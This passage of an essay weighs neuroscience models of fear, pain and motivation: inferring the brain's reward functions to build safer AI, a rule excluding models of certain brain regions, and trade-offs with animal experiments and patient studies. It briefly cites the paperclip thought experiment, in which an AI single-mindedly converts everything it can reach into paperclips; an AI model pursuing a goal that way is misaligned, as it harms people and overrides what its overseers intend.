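Some researchers want to understand motives like aggression to make artificial intelligence safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, discusses inferring the brain's reward functions, the rules that determine which events the brain treats as rewarding and how strongly. Engineers could then build the useful ones into AI systems and leave out those behind aggression or the pursuit of power.

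The proposal responds to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Mineault and colleagues expect that an agent with rewards derived from human ones would behave very differently. They suggest combining evidence from behaviour, anatomy and recordings to work out what human motives are, though they do not want to copy those motives exactly.

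The aggression studies suggest that leaving a motive out of a brain model could be difficult. Most of the hypothalamic cells that Nair and colleagues studied were active in several phases of an encounter, so an engineer could not remove the aggression by deleting a set of attack cells. The engineer would have to change how the whole group of cells behaves over time, which might also alter other social behaviour.

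Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who trained as a physicist, develops the idea in more detail in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), an online series that divides the brain into two systems. The larger one, which includes the cortex and most of the amygdala, is shaped almost entirely by learning during life. The smaller one, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits that determine what counts as good or bad. Byrnes thinks that a future AI might learn much as the cortex does, and that its designers would then need to know which inborn rewards make people care about one another.

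If Byrnes is right, the exclusion rule bars the wrong parts of the brain. It covers the insula, the cingulate and the amygdala, which in his account mostly learn, but mostly not the hypothalamus, where many motives begin. Researchers couldn't study those motives in the hypothalamus alone, though, because an inborn circuit cannot interpret a thought such as "my friend is in trouble" and has to rely on learned signals, some of them from the amygdala. In 2024 Byrnes published a sketch of how such signals might produce compassion. In 2025 he described two drives that could result, one that makes other people's happiness rewarding and one that makes their approval rewarding. Both are hypotheses, and testing them would require far better maps of the human hypothalamus and brainstem.

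A reward function is a description, and researchers may be able to work it out without running a simulation that feels fear or pain. The welfare question becomes more pressing if the project succeeds. Engineers would then train an AI with rewards modelled on the ones that make people suffer and rejoice, which, according to some theories, would give it functional valence. The exclusion rule would not apply, because the AI would contain no model of a listed region.

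### The animals a model might spare

The exclusion rule forbids these models but not experiments on animals, so it does more immediate harm if researchers who can't use a model use animals instead. One common way to study trauma is to give a rat 15 shocks in one box and later a single shock in another, to see whether the first experience has made it learn fear more readily. Researchers built the fear and stress model that includes hormones from data on rats and tested it against this protocol. If researchers could use a model like it to rule out a treatment idea, fewer rats would get the shocks.

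The same applies to pain research, where animals may live for weeks with damaged nerves. Models of vision could also replace some animal experiments, but rarely the most painful ones. The rule bars models of pain and fear, which are the replacements that could prevent the most suffering.

Whether a ban makes things worse overall depends on a few quantities. Let *n* be the number of animals that a model would spare and *a* the suffering of each. Let *p* be the chance that the model can suffer, *r* the number of times researchers run it, and *h* how bad each run would be if it can. The ban reduces expected suffering only if

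*p* × *r* × *h* > *n* × *a*

Suppose that a run would be as bad for the model as the experiment is for a rat, so that *h* equals *a*. If 40 runs would spare 10 rats, the ban is worthwhile only if the chance that the model can suffer is above 25%, and the chance is far lower than that for every model in this section. If it took a million runs to spare the same 10 rats, a chance above one in 100,000 would justify the ban. The number of runs can therefore matter as much as what the model contains, which favours limiting runs over banning regions.

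The main weakness in the case against the ban is that most of these models don't yet replace animals. Cattani and colleagues built their network from rodent recordings, and their finding that learning needs all three types of inhibitory cell is a prediction that researchers will want to test in more rodents. Redish's theory led Panlilio's group to give cocaine to rats. In the short run, a good model may lead to more animal experiments, in which case a ban would also spare animals.

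As the models improve, replacing animals with them should become more realistic, but the risk that the models themselves suffer might also grow. A model that could stand in for a rat in every test of pain would have to reproduce much of what happens in a rat in pain. The case for allowing a model is strongest when it can be used to answer a narrow question, such as whether a drug quiets a particular group of cells, without reproducing the rest of the animal.

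These models are also used for a purpose unrelated to animals, which is choosing a patient's treatment. Without a digital twin of the patient's brain, doctors try the options on the patient. Lia Domide, who works on the European project to develop virtual brain twins, told EBRAINS that people had begun to see the twin as an ethical "guinea pig" for making this choice.

### Whether other methods could supply the knowledge

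A defender of the exclusion rule can reply that science doesn't need simulated amygdalas. Abstract learning models can explain how fear spreads or fades, statistical decoders can measure pain, and patients who consent can tell researchers how they feel. If these methods supply most of the same knowledge, science would lose little by following the rule. Fear learning and chronic pain are good tests of this argument because researchers have already tried the alternatives in both.

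Werne, Chadwick and Seriès (2026), in *Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories*, present an abstract model of fear with modules named after the hippocampus, the cortex and the amygdala. Each module is a group of simple units with a particular job, not an attempt to copy the cells. When something bad happens in a place, the model links its memory of the place to units that promote fear. During simulated sleep, the hippocampus module replays the memory and the cortex module slowly stores it. The cortex module represents similar places less distinctly than the hippocampus module does, so over time the model's fear response spreads to places that merely resemble the original one, as it does in animals.

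The sleep phase also removes weak connections to the fear units and stabilises strong ones. When Werne and colleagues disrupted this process, their model became more prone to fear. This suggests how lost sleep after a trauma might contribute to post-traumatic stress disorder, and researchers could not have got the idea from a model of five realistic cells. The defender is right that an abstract model is enough for questions like this.

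But the abstract model has no VIP, SOM or PV cells, so it can't show what happens without them. A company developing a drug for one of these cell types would learn nothing from it. Experiments on human volunteers couldn't show this either. Researchers can teach people to fear a picture by pairing it with mild shocks, but a brain scan combines the activity of too many cells for researchers to tell the types apart.

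A researcher who switched from the detailed model to the abstract one to comply with the rule would be using a model with more functional valence. The abstract model has memories of bad places, a level of fear that can rise across many situations, and a way for later experience of safety to reduce that fear. These features are closer to the causal role of fear than anything in the five-cell network. It's also unclear whether the switch would satisfy an inspector, since the abstract model has parts labelled "amygdala".

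Research with decoders and consenting patients has so far done better for chronic pain than any circuit simulation. Researchers developed the implants that halved pain on average by stimulating patients' brains, asking how they felt and fitting a decoder to the answers. Patients can also report unpleasantness directly, while researchers have to infer it from a mouse's behaviour. In *Insula deep brain stimulation for refractory neuropathic pain treatment*, Cunha, Dongyang and colleagues describe a randomised trial that compared stimulation of the insula with a sham in people with nerve pain. Other work needs no surgery, such as *Anterior insular co-activation patterns associated with stress markers in chronic primary pain* (2026), which compared brain scans of 30 patients and 30 healthy people to see which regions were active together with the insula and whether the patterns were related to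 pain and stress.

The decoders and the scans also use data from barred regions, so this success supports the defender less than it seems to. If the rule covers every model with parameters taken from the cingulate or the insula, it also bars the statistical models offered as a substitute for simulation. The defender's reply works only if the rule exempts them.

Decoders also don't explain what they measure. In Shirvalkar and colleagues' study, the most useful rhythms differed between patients. When the researchers applied painful heat to the skin, they could decode the pain in only two of the four patients, and a decoder trained on chronic pain worked for heat in just one. A decoder can register that a patient feels better after taking a drug, but it can't predict the effect of a drug that nobody has taken. For that, researchers need a model of the cells the drug acts on, or they have to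 test the drug in an animal or a person.
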